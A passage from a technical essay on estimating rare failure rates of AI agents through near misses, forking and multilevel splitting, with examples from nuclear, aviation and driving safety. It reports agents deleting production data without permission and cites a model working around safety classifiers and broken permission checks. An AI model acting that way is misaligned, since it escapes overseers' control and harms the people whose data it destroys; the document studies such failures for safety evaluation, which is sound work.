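The NRC encountered another form of double counting when it tried to turn its precursors into a rate of core damage. For each precursor, its analysts estimate a conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have led to core damage. They can't restart a reactor from a near miss thousands of times, so they use an event tree, a diagram of the possible sequences of events with a probability for the success or failure of each safety system.

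Cooke and colleagues give an example from the Dresden 1 reactor in Illinois. For 360 hours, a fault in its sensors would have prevented an automatic shutdown if the water level in a drum had fallen too low. The analysts estimated a 0.023 chance that the dangerous trigger would occur in that time. Core damage would then follow if the operator failed to notice the low level, with probability 0.005, or if the operator noticed but emergency cooling failed, with probability 0.995 × 0.005. The conditional core damage probability was therefore

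0.023 × (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005) = 0.00023

Lewis (1984), in *Precursors in Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, multiplied the probability of a precursor by the probability that the rest of the system then fails, which is the same basic product the company uses. Adding up the conditional probabilities for all the precursors in a log of events and dividing by the number of reactor-years is a simple way to estimate this product, but it overestimates the rate of core damage, as Johnson and Rasmuson (1996) showed in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*.

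A simplified plant shows how that can happen. Suppose core damage occurs only if outside power fails while the backup generator is out of order. Power fails once every ten years, and the generator is out of order 1% of the time, so the two coincide about once in 1,000 years. An analyst gives each power failure a 1% chance of causing damage, which adds up to one accident in 1,000 years. The analyst also gives each generator fault its chance of coinciding with a power failure, and these chances add up to another accident in 1,000 years. The total is twice the true rate because each accident involves both kinds of precursor.

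The fictional company would make this mistake if it tracked permission errors as a separate kind of near miss and added the two results. The 18 deletions expected in its most dangerous group involve both a permission error and stray credentials, so both totals would include them.

The practical effect of the overestimate is less clear. Travers compared the NRC's annual index, which is the sum divided by reactor-years, with the plants' own risk studies. For 1992 to 1997, the index averaged 1.3 per 100,000 reactor-years, and the plants' estimates averaged 6.2. The NRC's staff considered these consistent to within an order of magnitude. Double counting raises the index, so it can't explain why the index was lower than the plants' estimates. Travers notes that the program also left out some routes to core damage, which would make the index too low.

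The agreement is weak evidence because the index varied nearly fiftyfold, from 3.0 per 100,000 reactor-years in 1994 to 0.06 in 1997. The staff mainly used the conditional probabilities to follow relative trends. In 1998, Harry Martz compared the sum with three other estimators in *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*. He could not measure the error of any of them because nobody knows the true rate.

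A few events can account for most of the sum. An NRC analysis found that a single fire at the Browns Ferry plant made up 93% of the total for 1975. Hunter reports 74 precursors for 2015 to 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. The number of near misses can therefore fall while the risk rises, and an uncertainty interval for the risk will be too narrow if it is based only on that number.

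### Encounters between aircraft

Aviation researchers estimate the rate of mid-air collisions in two parts:

collisions per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × probability of collision given an encounter

Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2009), in *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft*, describe how they built models of such encounters at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The models generate realistic starting positions and movements for two aircraft, typically covering the last minute or less before a possible collision. Researchers can simulate several million encounters in a few hours, with and without a collision-avoidance system. These simulations give a conditional probability, as forks do, because the models assume that earlier safeguards, such as instructions from air traffic control, have already failed to keep the aircraft apart.

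To see how often encounters happen, the researchers used data from 130 radars across the United States. They found about 1,600 encounters a day in which at least one aircraft was in contact with air traffic control, and about 400,000 over the whole period. They excluded formation flights and approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where aircraft fly near each other on purpose.

Estimating the collision rate requires both the paths of aircraft and the density of traffic, and the radars recorded both. For gliders, balloons and other aircraft that radar tracks poorly, the researchers collected more than 96,000 satellite-navigation tracks, many of which pilots had uploaded to websites. These tracks showed how such aircraft move but not how many are in the air at once, so the resulting models can help estimate the chance of a collision given an encounter, but not how often encounters happen.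 Similarly, an AI company can't tell from a collection of alarming transcripts sent in by users how often its agents reach such states.

### Why a reach rate does not carry over

Encounter models also go out of date. Kochenderfer and colleagues wrote that the existing US models were more than a decade old and did not reflect the growth of regional jets, denser traffic or the smaller vertical separation allowed at high altitudes. An AI company can change its agent's model, tasks and permissions in an afternoon, so estimates of how often the agent reaches near-miss states could go out of date much faster.

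The reach rate depends on everything the agent does before the near miss. A new model that explores more files before starting work may find more passwords, even if it handles them more carefully. If the company's reach rate doubled to 0.4% and the conditional failure rate fell to 10%, deletions through stray credentials would rise from 3 to 4 in 10,000, even though the new model would look safer in a test that used only forks.

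Permission settings can change the reach rate even more. If the company stops the agent from reading files outside its project, most of the stray passwords may disappear from its logs. If the company gives the agent production credentials for every job, the reach rate for stray credentials may also fall, because the agent no longer needs to find any. Any deletions would then happen without the agent first finding stray credentials, and the overall failure rate could rise.

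The company can calculate how a change in the mix of tasks would affect its failure rates. Of its 200 entries, 80 came from jobs involving a test database. If 10,000 of the 100,000 episodes were such jobs, the reach rate was 0.8% for database jobs and about 0.13% for the rest. If database jobs grow from 10% to 30% of the work, the overall reach rate rises from 0.2% to 0.33%, even if the agent behaves exactly as before on each kind of job. The conditional failure rate also rises, from 15% to about 25%, because near misses in database jobs are more likely to end in failure. Together, these changes raise the rate of deletion through stray credentials from 3 to about 8.5 in 10,000.

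The company can make this adjustment only for a new mix of familiar jobs, and only if it has recorded a separate rate for each kind of job. If the model or its permissions change, the company has to measure the reach rate again on a sample of ordinary tasks. If the new agent entered the near-miss set in 10 of 5,000 episodes, the 95% interval for its reach rate would run from 0.11% to 0.37%. That interval is too wide to detect a small change, but it would rule out a tenfold increase.

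## Combining the stages into one rate, with its uncertainty

The company multiplied a reach rate of 0.2% by a conditional failure rate of 15% and got 3 deletions in 10,000 episodes. Two factors are enough because a few hundred forks can measure 15% reasonably well. If only 1 in 1,000 continuations from stray credentials ended in deletion, the testers would need about 100,000 forks for a typical error of 10% of the rate, so they would do better to fork again from a point nearer the deletion.

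### Splitting one rare failure into stages

Multilevel splitting is the general form of this idea. Testers define a sequence of increasingly dangerous sets of states, or stages, such that no episode can reach a later stage without passing through the earlier ones. The probability of failing by this route is then a product:

P(reach stage 1) × P(reach stage 2 given stage 1) × … × P(failure given the last stage)

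The product can be tiny even if none of the factors is. Suppose the 1-in-1,000 failure happens in three stages, each with a 10% chance. If the states within each stage are equally dangerous, about 2,700 forks per stage, or 8,100 in all, would give the same 10% typical error as 100,000 forks that run straight through. The forks are also shorter, because each stops when it reaches the next stage.

*Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) credits the method to Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris, who published it in 1951 for a problem in particle physics. Very few simulated particles get through a thick barrier, so the simulation makes several copies of a particle that gets partway and lets each copy continue independently.

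Splitting can give a much more precise estimate than the same number of ordinary runs. The relative variance of an estimate is the square of its typical error, measured as a fraction of the true value. With n ordinary runs and a small failure probability p, it is about 1/(pn). According to Bernard and colleagues, the lowest relative variance that splitting can achieve is ln(1/p)/n. For a failure that happens in 3 of 10,000 episodes, those are about 3,333/n and 8/n. This comparison overstates splitting's advantage, though, because each of its n runs may restart at many stages and so use more compute than an ordinary run.

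For an AI agent, the steps are:

1. Run ordinary episodes and save the complete state whenever one enters the first stage. The share of episodes that enter is the first factor.
2. Draw a saved state at random and fork the agent from it. Stop the fork when it enters the next stage or the episode ends. Do this many times, with a new random draw each time.
3. Record the share of forks that entered the next stage, which is the next factor, and save the state in which each of them entered.
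4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new collection of states until the next stage is the failure itself.
5. Multiply the factors.

*Forward Flux Sampling-type schemes for simulating rare events*, by Allen, Frenkel and ten Wolde, analyzes this version, in which the testers decide in advance how many forks to run at each stage. Another version splits every run that reaches a new stage into a set number of copies. In *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (1999), Paul Glasserman and co-authors found that the splitting should keep the expected number of runs reaching each stage roughly constant. If 30% of copies reach the next stage, each run should split into three or four. With five copies each, the number of runs would grow 58-fold over ten such stages, and with two it would shrink to less than a hundredth. Dean and Dupuis, in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007),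 consider runaway growth the worse problem because it can make the calculation impossible to finish.

### Where the later stages have to start

To follow the company's agent through a second stage, we replace the three earlier groups of near-miss states with two that also average 15%. Of the 200 states, 20 are severe and 180 are mild. The next stage is an attempt, in which the agent sends a command to delete production data. Many attempts have no effect because the server refuses the login or the credentials lack the right permission.

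| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss states | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Chance of an attempt | 75% | 25% | 30% |
| Expected attempts | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Chance that an attempt takes effect | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Expected deletions | 12 | 18 | 30 |

The product is 0.002 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000, as before.

The 50% depends on the second stage's entrance distribution, which is the mix of states in which attempts happen. This mix differs from the first stage's because the agent is more likely to make an attempt from severe states, which are 10% of near misses but produce 25% of attempts.

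A tester could easily get this wrong while trying to be fair. Suppose the tester forks each of the 200 near-miss states until one fork makes an attempt, saves that one attempt, and starts the last stage from the 200 saved attempts. Every near-miss state now has equal representation, but the severe states supply only 10% of the starting points. The last factor comes out as

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.44

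and the final rate as 2.64 in 10,000, which is 12% too low.

The error can be much larger. If the agent attempted deletion from 90% of severe states and 1% of mild ones, and its attempts took effect at the same rates, the correct last factor would be about 0.76. The same mistake would still give 0.44, making the estimate about 42% too low. If attempts from severe states were less likely to take effect than those from mild ones, the estimate would instead be too high.

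Drawing at random from all the attempts the forks made avoids the problem. Forks from severe states lead to attempts more often, so severe states automatically appear in the new collection in the right proportion.

Dean and Dupuis describe another way to keep the proportions right: give each run a weight and divide it among the copies whenever the run splits. Suppose the testers run five forks from each near-miss state, each with weight 1/5, and then four forks from each attempt, each with weight 1/20. On average, a severe state produces 5 × 0.75 × 4 × 0.80 = 12 deletions, with a total weight of 12/20, or 60%, and a mild state produces 5 × 0.25 × 4 × 0.40 = 2, with a total weight of 2/20, or 10%. These total weights are the correct per-state failure probabilities, and their average over the 200 states is 15%.

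An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true value. The product of the stage rates is unbiased if each stage starts from states that runs in the previous stage reached, in proportion to their weights, and if the saved states are complete and each fork uses fresh randomness. Testers who choose some states more often must correct the weights. Testers who build each stage's starting state by hand, as in the milestone method, need some other reason to believe that it represents what the agent would have reached.

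Testers also have to keep the results that come out as zero. If 5% of forks reach the next stage and the testers run only ten, there is a 60% chance that none will, and the estimate for the whole chain is then zero. If the testers treated every such result as a failed experiment and started again, their estimates for this stage would average 12.5%, two and a half times the true value.

### Letting the runs set the stages

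Testers don't always know in advance where to put the stages. If a stage is too hard to reach, almost no forks get there. Adaptive multilevel splitting uses the runs to place the stages.

This method requires a score for how close each state is to failure. Suppose testers run 100 episodes to the end and note the highest score each one reached. They discard the run with the lowest score and replace it by forking one of the other 99, chosen at random, from the moment it first exceeded that score. Each round multiplies the estimate by 99/100. They repeat this until every run's highest score is past a final threshold, and then multiply the estimate by the share of runs that ended in failure.

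With an ideal score, estimating a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would take about 800 rounds. The estimate's typical error would be about 28%, compared with about 190% for 900 ordinary episodes.

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved that choosing the stages after looking at the results doesn't bias the estimate, whatever the score, the number of runs, or the minimum number that testers discard in each round. Earlier proofs had covered only an idealized case in which the score is q(s), the exact probability of failure from each state. The new proof tracks the expected value of the estimate, given the results so far. This value is a martingale, meaning that on average it doesn't change from one round to the next. By a standard theorem, stopping a martingale according to a rule that uses only past results leaves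 its average unchanged, under conditions that the algorithm meets.

The guarantee depends on how the algorithm handles ties. If several runs share the lowest score, it must discard all of them and adjust that round's factor to match. Bréhier and colleagues tested this on a simulated random walk with a true probability of 3.60 in 10,000. The correct algorithm returned 3.60 in 10,000 with 10 to 200 runs. A version that discarded only one run, even when there were ties, returned 1.74 in 10,000. At a true probability of about 1.2 in 10 billion, that version's estimate was almost 100 times too low. Ties were fairly unusual in that simulation, but they would be common if a language model rated an agent's behavior on a five-point scale.

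An unbiased method can still give a misleading answer most of the time. In another test, Bréhier and colleagues simulated a particle that could cross between two valleys by either of two channels. They compared three scores and ran the algorithm 6 million times with each. In one of the hardest cases, the largest 100 of the 6 million estimates accounted for about 90% of the average. A researcher who ran the algorithm a few thousand times would probably have missed all of these and reported a figure that was far too low, with a narrow confidence interval.

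The intervals for the three scores often did not overlap until the number of repetitions was very large. Every score should give the same answer on average, so testers can treat disagreement as a warning. For the company, one score might measure how close the agent is to logging in to the database, and another how close it is to running a script that deletes data. If the two gave clearly different rates, at least one estimate would need more runs.

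### Adding up the uncertainty

The final rate is a product, so an error in any factor affects the whole result by the same percentage. If the errors are small and independent, the relative variances approximately add:

relative variance of the product ≈ sum of the relative variances of the factors

The company found 200 near misses in 100,000 episodes, so the relative variance of its reach rate is 0.998/200, or about 0.005. If 1,000 independent forks gave a conditional failure rate of 15%, that estimate would have a relative variance of 0.85/(0.15 × 1,000), or about 0.0057. The two variances would add up to about 0.0107, giving the combined rate a typical error of about 10%.

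An approximate 95% interval for a product runs from the estimate divided by e^(1.96s) to the estimate multiplied by e^(1.96s), where s is the typical error as a fraction of the estimate. Here the interval would be about 2.5 to 3.7 in 10,000. If the near-miss detector's recall were also estimated, it would be one more factor in the product. A recall of 80% with a typical error of five percentage points would add (0.05/0.80)², or about 0.004, to s².

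The rate of failures by other routes is added to the product rather than multiplied by it, so the ordinary variances add instead of the relative ones.

### Forks that share a starting state

The company's 1,000 forks are not independent if several start from the same state. Twenty forks from a severe state will mostly end the same way, so they provide less information about the average near miss than 20 forks from 20 different states.

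Statisticians measure this agreement with the intracluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if every state has the same failure probability, and 1 if each state always leads to the same outcome. With an average failure probability p, and a variance U among the states' true failure probabilities,

ρ = U / (p(1 − p))

For the company, severe states fail 60% of the time and mild ones 10%. The variance is

U = 0.10 × 0.60² + 0.90 × 0.10² − 0.15² = 0.0225

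so ρ is 0.0225/0.1275, or about 0.18.

Allen and colleagues call U the landscape variance. With n randomly chosen states and m forks from each, the relative variance of the conditional failure rate is

(1/n) × [(1 − p)/(pm) + (U/p²) × (1 − 1/m)]

The first term in the brackets comes from the randomness of individual forks, and more forks per state reduce it. The second comes from differences between states, and only more states can reduce it. The same formula in terms of ρ is

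(1 − p)/(pnm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

which is the relative variance for nm independent forks, multiplied by a penalty for sharing starting states.

If the company runs 20 forks from each of 50 states, the penalty is about 4.4, so the 1,000 forks give only as much information as about 230 independent ones. Running five forks from each of 200 states instead lowers the penalty to 1.7 and raises the equivalent number of independent forks to about 590.

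| Design | Relative variance from forks | Total with reach rate | 95% interval, per 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 states × 20 forks | 0.0247 | 0.0297 | 2.1 to 4.2 |
| 200 states × 5 forks | 0.0097 | 0.0147 | 2.4 to 3.8 |
| Either design, wrongly treating the forks as independent | 0.0057 | 0.0107 | 2.5 to 3.7 |

More forks can't make up for having too few states. With 50 states, even a million forks from each would give an interval of about 2.2 to 4.1, which is wider than the interval from 200 states with five forks each.

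Without forks, the company would need about 227,000 ordinary episodes to match the typical error of the 200-state design, but only about 112,000 to match that of the 50-state design. It already has 100,000 in its log, so 1,000 forks from 50 states are hardly better than counting the logged deletions. Unlimited forks from all 200 states would reduce the typical error to 10%, the same as 333,000 ordinary episodes. To reduce it further, the company would have to find more near misses. Forking helps much more when deletions are so rare that the log contains none.

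The overall failure rate also includes the five logged deletions by other routes, or 0.5 in 10,000. With the 200-state design, the typical errors of the two parts are about 0.36 and 0.22 in 10,000. The two parts add up to an overall rate of 3.5 in 10,000, with an interval of about 2.8 to 4.4.

The right number of forks per state depends on costs. If rebuilding a state costs C and running a fork costs c, the most efficient number is the square root of

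(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ

For the company, this is about two forks per state if rebuilding a state costs the same as a fork, and about seven if it costs ten times as much. A team that has already used every state in its log can still benefit from more forks, but each additional fork helps less.

Testers can estimate U from the forks themselves. Allen and colleagues fire the same number of runs, m, from each state, count the successes, and calculate the variance V of these counts across states. Then

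U = (V/m − p(1 − p)) / (m − 1)

With five forks per state, the company would expect the number of deletions per state to have a variance of about 1.09, compared with 0.64 if all the states were equally dangerous. The calculation needs at least two forks per state.

The width of the interval depends heavily on how much the failure probability varies between states. The company's earlier three groups, with failure probabilities of 2%, 16% and 90%, also average 15%, but their ρ is 0.52. The interval would then be 1.8 to 5.0 for 50 states and 2.2 to 4.0 for 200 states. A tester who reports only the total number of forks therefore omits most of what a reader needs to judge the estimate, including the number of states and how much they vary.

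### Shared ancestors across stages

Errors can also be correlated across stages. If a sample contains too many severe states, the company will overestimate both the chance of an attempt and the chance that an attempt takes effect. Suppose the testers run so many forks that the choice of the 200 starting states is the only source of error. Each of the two estimates then has a relative variance of 0.25/200, and adding these gives 0.5/200. The true relative variance of their product is 1/200, twice as much, because the two errors tend to go in the same direction.

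Allen and colleagues expected the main limit on their formulas to be the assumption that the stages are independent. The formulas predicted the variance very well for a particle moving in two dimensions. For two more complex systems, a genetic switch and a polymer passing through a pore, their predictions of the variance and the amount of computation could be wrong by a factor of about ten.

Testers can avoid this assumption by treating each original near-miss state and everything that descends from it as one family. They redraw 200 families at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the product of the later stages. After repeating this about a thousand times, they can use the spread of the results as the uncertainty from the forks and combine it with the uncertainty in the reach rate. If several near misses came from the same password, their families should be treated as one.

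For the same reason, the earliest states need the most care. *Practical guide to replica exchange transition interface sampling and forward flux sampling* (2022) notes that every later path descends from the states collected at the first stage. If a kind of near miss is absent from that collection, it can't appear later, however many forks the testers run. Sampling the early stages well can greatly reduce the landscape variance, according to *Studying Rare Events using Forward-Flux Sampling* (2019).

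Some of the original states also drop out by chance as the stages go on. Allen and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a small population comes to descend from only a few ancestors. Hundreds of simulated deletions may trace back to three or four distinct near misses, so testers should report both numbers.

### Staged estimates for language models

Several groups applied staged estimation to AI models in 2026, but they defined the stages on prompts or a network's internal values rather than on the steps of an agent's work. Their methods mostly derive from subset simulation, a form of splitting that engineers use to estimate how often a structure will fail. The randomness there is usually in the inputs, such as the load on a bridge, so rerunning the same input would give the same result. The method instead makes small random changes to inputs that have already passed one threshold.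 It keeps a change only if the new input still passes that threshold, and uses the resulting inputs to estimate the chance of passing the next one.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, did this with prompts. Their method, RARETRAP, turns random numbers into text and sends it to a model that always picks its most likely next token. The stages were increasingly long or repetitive responses, which waste computing power. The researchers tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could estimate the probability of severe cases with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates varied substantially with the model and the method of generating prompts, so the researchers present them as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as forecasts of how often users will see such responses.

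*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often a small language model would choose a particular token, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Its method works in stages, each bringing the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) closer to values that would produce the token. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the method beat the strongest existing one on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. The older method tended to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. The new method samples from a fitted approximation of the model's activations, so its estimates are unbiased only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

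Both methods rely on a score that someone has specified. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses learned representations to measure how close an input is to a region of failures. On a standard test of handwritten digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of conventional subset simulation. The paper also estimates rates of attempts to bypass a language model's safeguards, using the internal values of a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B. When at least 1 in 1,000 users was an attacker, the average error was 2.6%, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

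A good score is harder to find for an agent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uses a combination of tools to delete important data. A score that only records whether the deletion has happened stays at zero until it does, so it can't guide the search. The ideal score would be the probability of eventual deletion from each point in the run, but its value at the start is the number researchers want to estimate. Calculating it exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, and even the small model GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences.

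Yang and colleagues use importance sampling instead of stages. They alter a model's weights so that the rare event happens more often, then correct for the change by weighting each output by how likely the original model was to produce it. For events with probabilities from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training counted. Individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of estimates for these events fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

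Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used another form of importance sampling on a small model that writes children's stories. They repeatedly cut a story at some point, had the model write a new ending, and favored endings with unusual properties, such as being very hard to read. This resembles forking, except that the selection deliberately distorts how often each kind of ending appears, and the researchers have to correct for this afterwards. Yang and colleagues found that the method produced no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

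The company does not need a continuous score because a program can check whether each stage has occurred: a working password appears in the agent's context, the agent sends a delete command, and the data disappears. Other failures may develop without such clear steps. If an agent gradually misunderstands its task, for instance, testers may have no obvious place to put the next stage.

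## When starting states are chosen selectively

The company's testers forked the agent from a random sample of its 200 near-miss states. Many testers instead choose states that are interesting or easy to obtain, such as the most alarming ones, the ones that led to an incident, or the ones they can still rebuild. This changes the proportion of severe states, where 60% of forks end in deletion, to mild ones, where 10% do. The company has 20 severe states and 180 mild ones, so the correct average is 15%. A sample with a different mix gives a different average, and running more forks from the same states doesn't correct the error.

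### Severe states and failed runs

Testers who fork only the 20 severe states get a conditional failure rate of 60%. Multiplying this by the reach rate of 0.2% gives 12 deletions in 10,000 episodes, four times the correct figure of 3. The 60% is still accurate for severe states, so testers can multiply it by the rate at which episodes enter a severe state, 20 in 100,000. This gives 1.2 deletions through severe states in 10,000 episodes, which is a lower bound on the rate through all near misses.

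Starting from runs that failed also gives too high an answer, but the reason is less obvious. The company expects 30 of its 200 episodes to end in deletion, 12 from severe states and 18 from mild ones. Suppose testers go back to the first near-miss state in each of these 30 episodes and fork the agent from there. On average, the share of forks that end in deletion is

(12 × 0.60 + 18 × 0.10) / 30 = 0.30

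This is twice the correct rate. Severe states lead to deletion more often, so they make up 40% of the failed episodes but only 10% of the near misses.

A state's chance of appearing among the failures is proportional to q(s). With p as the correct average and U as the variance of q(s) among states, forks from failed runs therefore give an average of

p + U/p

For the company, that is 0.15 + 0.0225/0.15 = 0.30. The bias disappears if all states are equally dangerous, and it grows as their failure probabilities become more varied. With the company's earlier three groups, whose failure probabilities were 2%, 16% and 90%, forks from failed runs would give an estimate of 59%. U can't be negative, so on average this method's estimate is at least as high as the conditional failure rate.

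### Anthropic's resampled coding sessions

Anthropic has tested models by restarting them from failed runs. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, it searched internal sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, for sessions where a model had acted destructively, such as by deleting files or killing jobs without explicit permission. It cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each write one new action. Both acted destructively less than half the time, even though every original session had ended in a destructive action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that such behavior is abnormal.

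These rates are probably still much higher than the rates from typical near misses, because the original sessions had all gone wrong and the new continuations started at the last moment before they did. If the company's testers forked each of the 30 failed episodes at the moment the agent sent the delete command, they would get a failure rate of 56%, compared with 30% from the first near-miss state in the same episodes.

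Selecting on failure can also distort a comparison between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that models are more likely to act destructively when they continue their own transcripts, and attributes this to selection effects. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 in these tests, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model's transcripts Anthropic used.

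Suppose agents A and B both fail 15% of the time on average, but the states that are severe for A are no more dangerous than average for B, and vice versa. Testers collect A's failed runs and restart both agents from states in those runs. A fails 30% of the time and B 15%, so A looks twice as dangerous. If the testers had used B's failed runs, B would have looked twice as dangerous. Averaging over both sets gives 22.5% for each agent, which is a fair comparison, although both figures are still above the true average of 15%.

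Anthropic used this remedy for Mythos 5. It collected transcripts from several Mythos and Opus versions, tested each model on every set, and averaged the results. The models could take up to eight actions, because in early experiments the first destructive command came after the eighth action in fewer than 2% of continuations. Mythos 5 acted destructively about as often as Mythos Preview and more often than Opus 4.8, and its destructive actions tended to have wider effects than those of either. Averaging fully corrects a comparison only if each model has supplied some of the failures. A new model that has supplied none has an advantage, because testers didn't choose any of the starting states based on its mistakes.

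The same effect occurs in tests that don't use forks. Anthropic built a set of 500 prompts that ask for a tool the model doesn't have, choosing cases in which Opus 4.6 had invented a result. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.6 therefore scores worse on this set than other models.

Anthropic flagged 1–2% of Claude Code sessions for destructive behavior. This figure counts sessions that had already gone wrong, not all those that came close, so multiplying it by the rate from the resampled transcripts would not give an overall failure rate. Monitoring also measures how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helpers with such checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

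### Runs that ended safely

In everyday language, a near miss is an event that ended harmlessly. A company that follows this usage might file its 30 deletions as incidents and keep a separate list of 170 near misses. That list would include 8 severe states and 162 mild ones, on average, so forks from it would give

(8 × 0.60 + 162 × 0.10) / 170 ≈ 0.124

With 170 entries in 100,000 episodes, the product is 2.1 deletions per 10,000 episodes, 30% below the correct figure. It is too low because the company left out some entries that were more dangerous than average.

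Adding the 30 logged deletions back doesn't fix this. Judging by the forks, about 21 of the 170 harmless episodes would end in deletion if the company ran them again. Adding those 21 to the 30 logged deletions gives a rate of 5.1 in 10,000, which is too high because it combines what happened in some episodes with what might have happened in the others.

Leaving out the failed runs matters less when failures are rare. If every failure probability were 100 times lower, leaving them out would make the product only 0.3% too low, but forking only from failed runs would still give twice the correct rate.

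Research on driving has a similar problem. The 100-Car study recorded drivers around Washington, DC, for a year, covering about 2 million miles. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* uses 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes from that study, after excluding incomplete and unclear records. It defines a near-crash as an event in which the driver avoids a crash with a quick maneuver, such as braking or steering.

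Crashes make up 8% of these 828 events. This would be the chance that a near-crash situation ends in a crash only if crashes and near-crashes began in the same situations, and they may not have. A driver who is looking at a phone and never reacts can have a crash but not a near-crash under this definition, so a study of near-crashes alone would contain too few situations in which drivers fail to notice the danger.

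Researchers also have to find the near-crashes in thousands of hours of video. In the driving study behind *Association of Photopic and Mesopic Contrast Sensitivity in older drivers*, analysts reviewed video when sensors detected a large change in speed or position, a safety system such as anti-lock braking activated, the driver pressed a button, or the analysts noticed an event themselves. If a car narrowly misses a pedestrian the driver never sees, it may set off none of the automatic triggers.

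The threshold for a near-crash also changes the mix of events. *Investigating the Significant Individual Historical Factors of Driving Risk* counts a near-crash whenever the car decelerates at more than 0.4 meters per second squared, follows less than 0.6 seconds behind another vehicle, or has brake pressure above a set level. It cites earlier work that required a deceleration of 1.5 meters per second squared. The lower threshold includes much gentler braking, and the following-distance rule includes drivers who tailgate without having to swerve.

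### States sampled by the clock

Some logging systems save an agent's state at random moments. If testers sample from the saved states in which the agent holds stray credentials, they are more likely to pick episodes in which it holds them for longer.

Suppose the agent holds the credentials for 30 turns in a severe episode and 10 turns in a mild one. Severe episodes then account for 600 of the 2,400 turns, or 25%. Even if the testers go back to the first near-miss state in each episode they draw, they get

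0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.225

The bias can also lower the average. If severe episodes last 10 turns and mild ones 30, severe episodes account for 200 of 5,600 turns, and the average falls to about 11.8%. Fast failures are especially easy to miss. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database in nine seconds, so a system that saved the state every few minutes would probably have recorded nothing between when the agent found the token and when it deleted the database.

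Restarting from the sampled moment introduces another error. An agent that has ignored a password for 25 turns may be less likely to use it than one that has just found it, and it has fewer turns left in which to do so. Testers can avoid both errors by drawing episodes at random and starting from the first near-miss state in each.

### States picked after the forks

Testers can also bias the result after drawing the starting states fairly. Suppose they run five forks from each of 200 states, then discard as uninformative every state whose forks produced no deletions. They keep about 94 states, including nearly all the severe ones and about 41% of the mild ones. The deletion rate across the remaining forks is 32%.

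This figure is too high for two reasons. The remaining states are more dangerous than average, with a true failure probability of about 21%. Many of the mild ones also remain only because one of their five forks happened to end in deletion, and the testers counted that same deletion in the rate. Running new forks from the 94 states would remove the effect of luck, but the rate would still be about 21%, not the 15% that the testers want.

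Researchers sometimes have good reason to discard states this way. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier training method, PivotRL, that samples several actions at each step of a run and trains only on the steps where those actions receive different rewards. A model learns little from a step where every action earns the same reward. But a failure rate measured only on the steps PivotRL keeps wouldn't apply to the others.

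Testers can use a first round of forks to decide which states to test further, but they should decide in advance how the results will affect that choice. They also need to record each state's chance of selection and run new forks for the estimate.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

The inclusion probability of a near-miss state is the chance that testers choose it as a starting point for forks. If they know this probability for every state they fork, they can correct for selective choice by weighting each state by one divided by its inclusion probability, a method called inverse-probability weighting. A state with a 1-in-9 chance of selection gets a weight of 9, so it represents itself and eight similar states that the testers did not choose.

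Suppose the testers want to study all the severe states closely but can rebuild only 40 states. They rebuild all 20 severe states and a random 20 of the 180 mild ones.

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss states | 20 | 180 |
| States forked | 20 | 20 |
| Inclusion probability | 1 | 1/9 |
| Weight of each state | 1 | 9 |
| Failure probability | 60% | 10% |

The raw average over the 40 states is

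(20 × 0.60 + 20 × 0.10) / 40 = 0.35

which would give 7 deletions in 10,000 episodes. The weighted average is

(20 × 1 × 0.60 + 20 × 9 × 0.10) / (20 × 1 + 20 × 9) = 30/200 = 0.15

which gives the correct 3 in 10,000. If some states have more forks than others, the testers should first average the forks from each state and then apply the weights to those averages.

Choosing states selectively, with known probabilities, can give a more precise estimate than a simple random sample. With 25 forks from each of the 40 selected states, the weighted estimate of the average over the company's 200 states has a typical error of about 1.2 percentage points. A simple random sample of 40 states, also with 25 forks each, has a typical error of about 2.4 points because the number of severe states in the sample varies by chance.

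Testers can choose this way using an imperfect measure of severity, such as a language model's guess or the number of permission errors in the log, as long as they use it to set the selection probabilities before they draw the starting states. A poor measure makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

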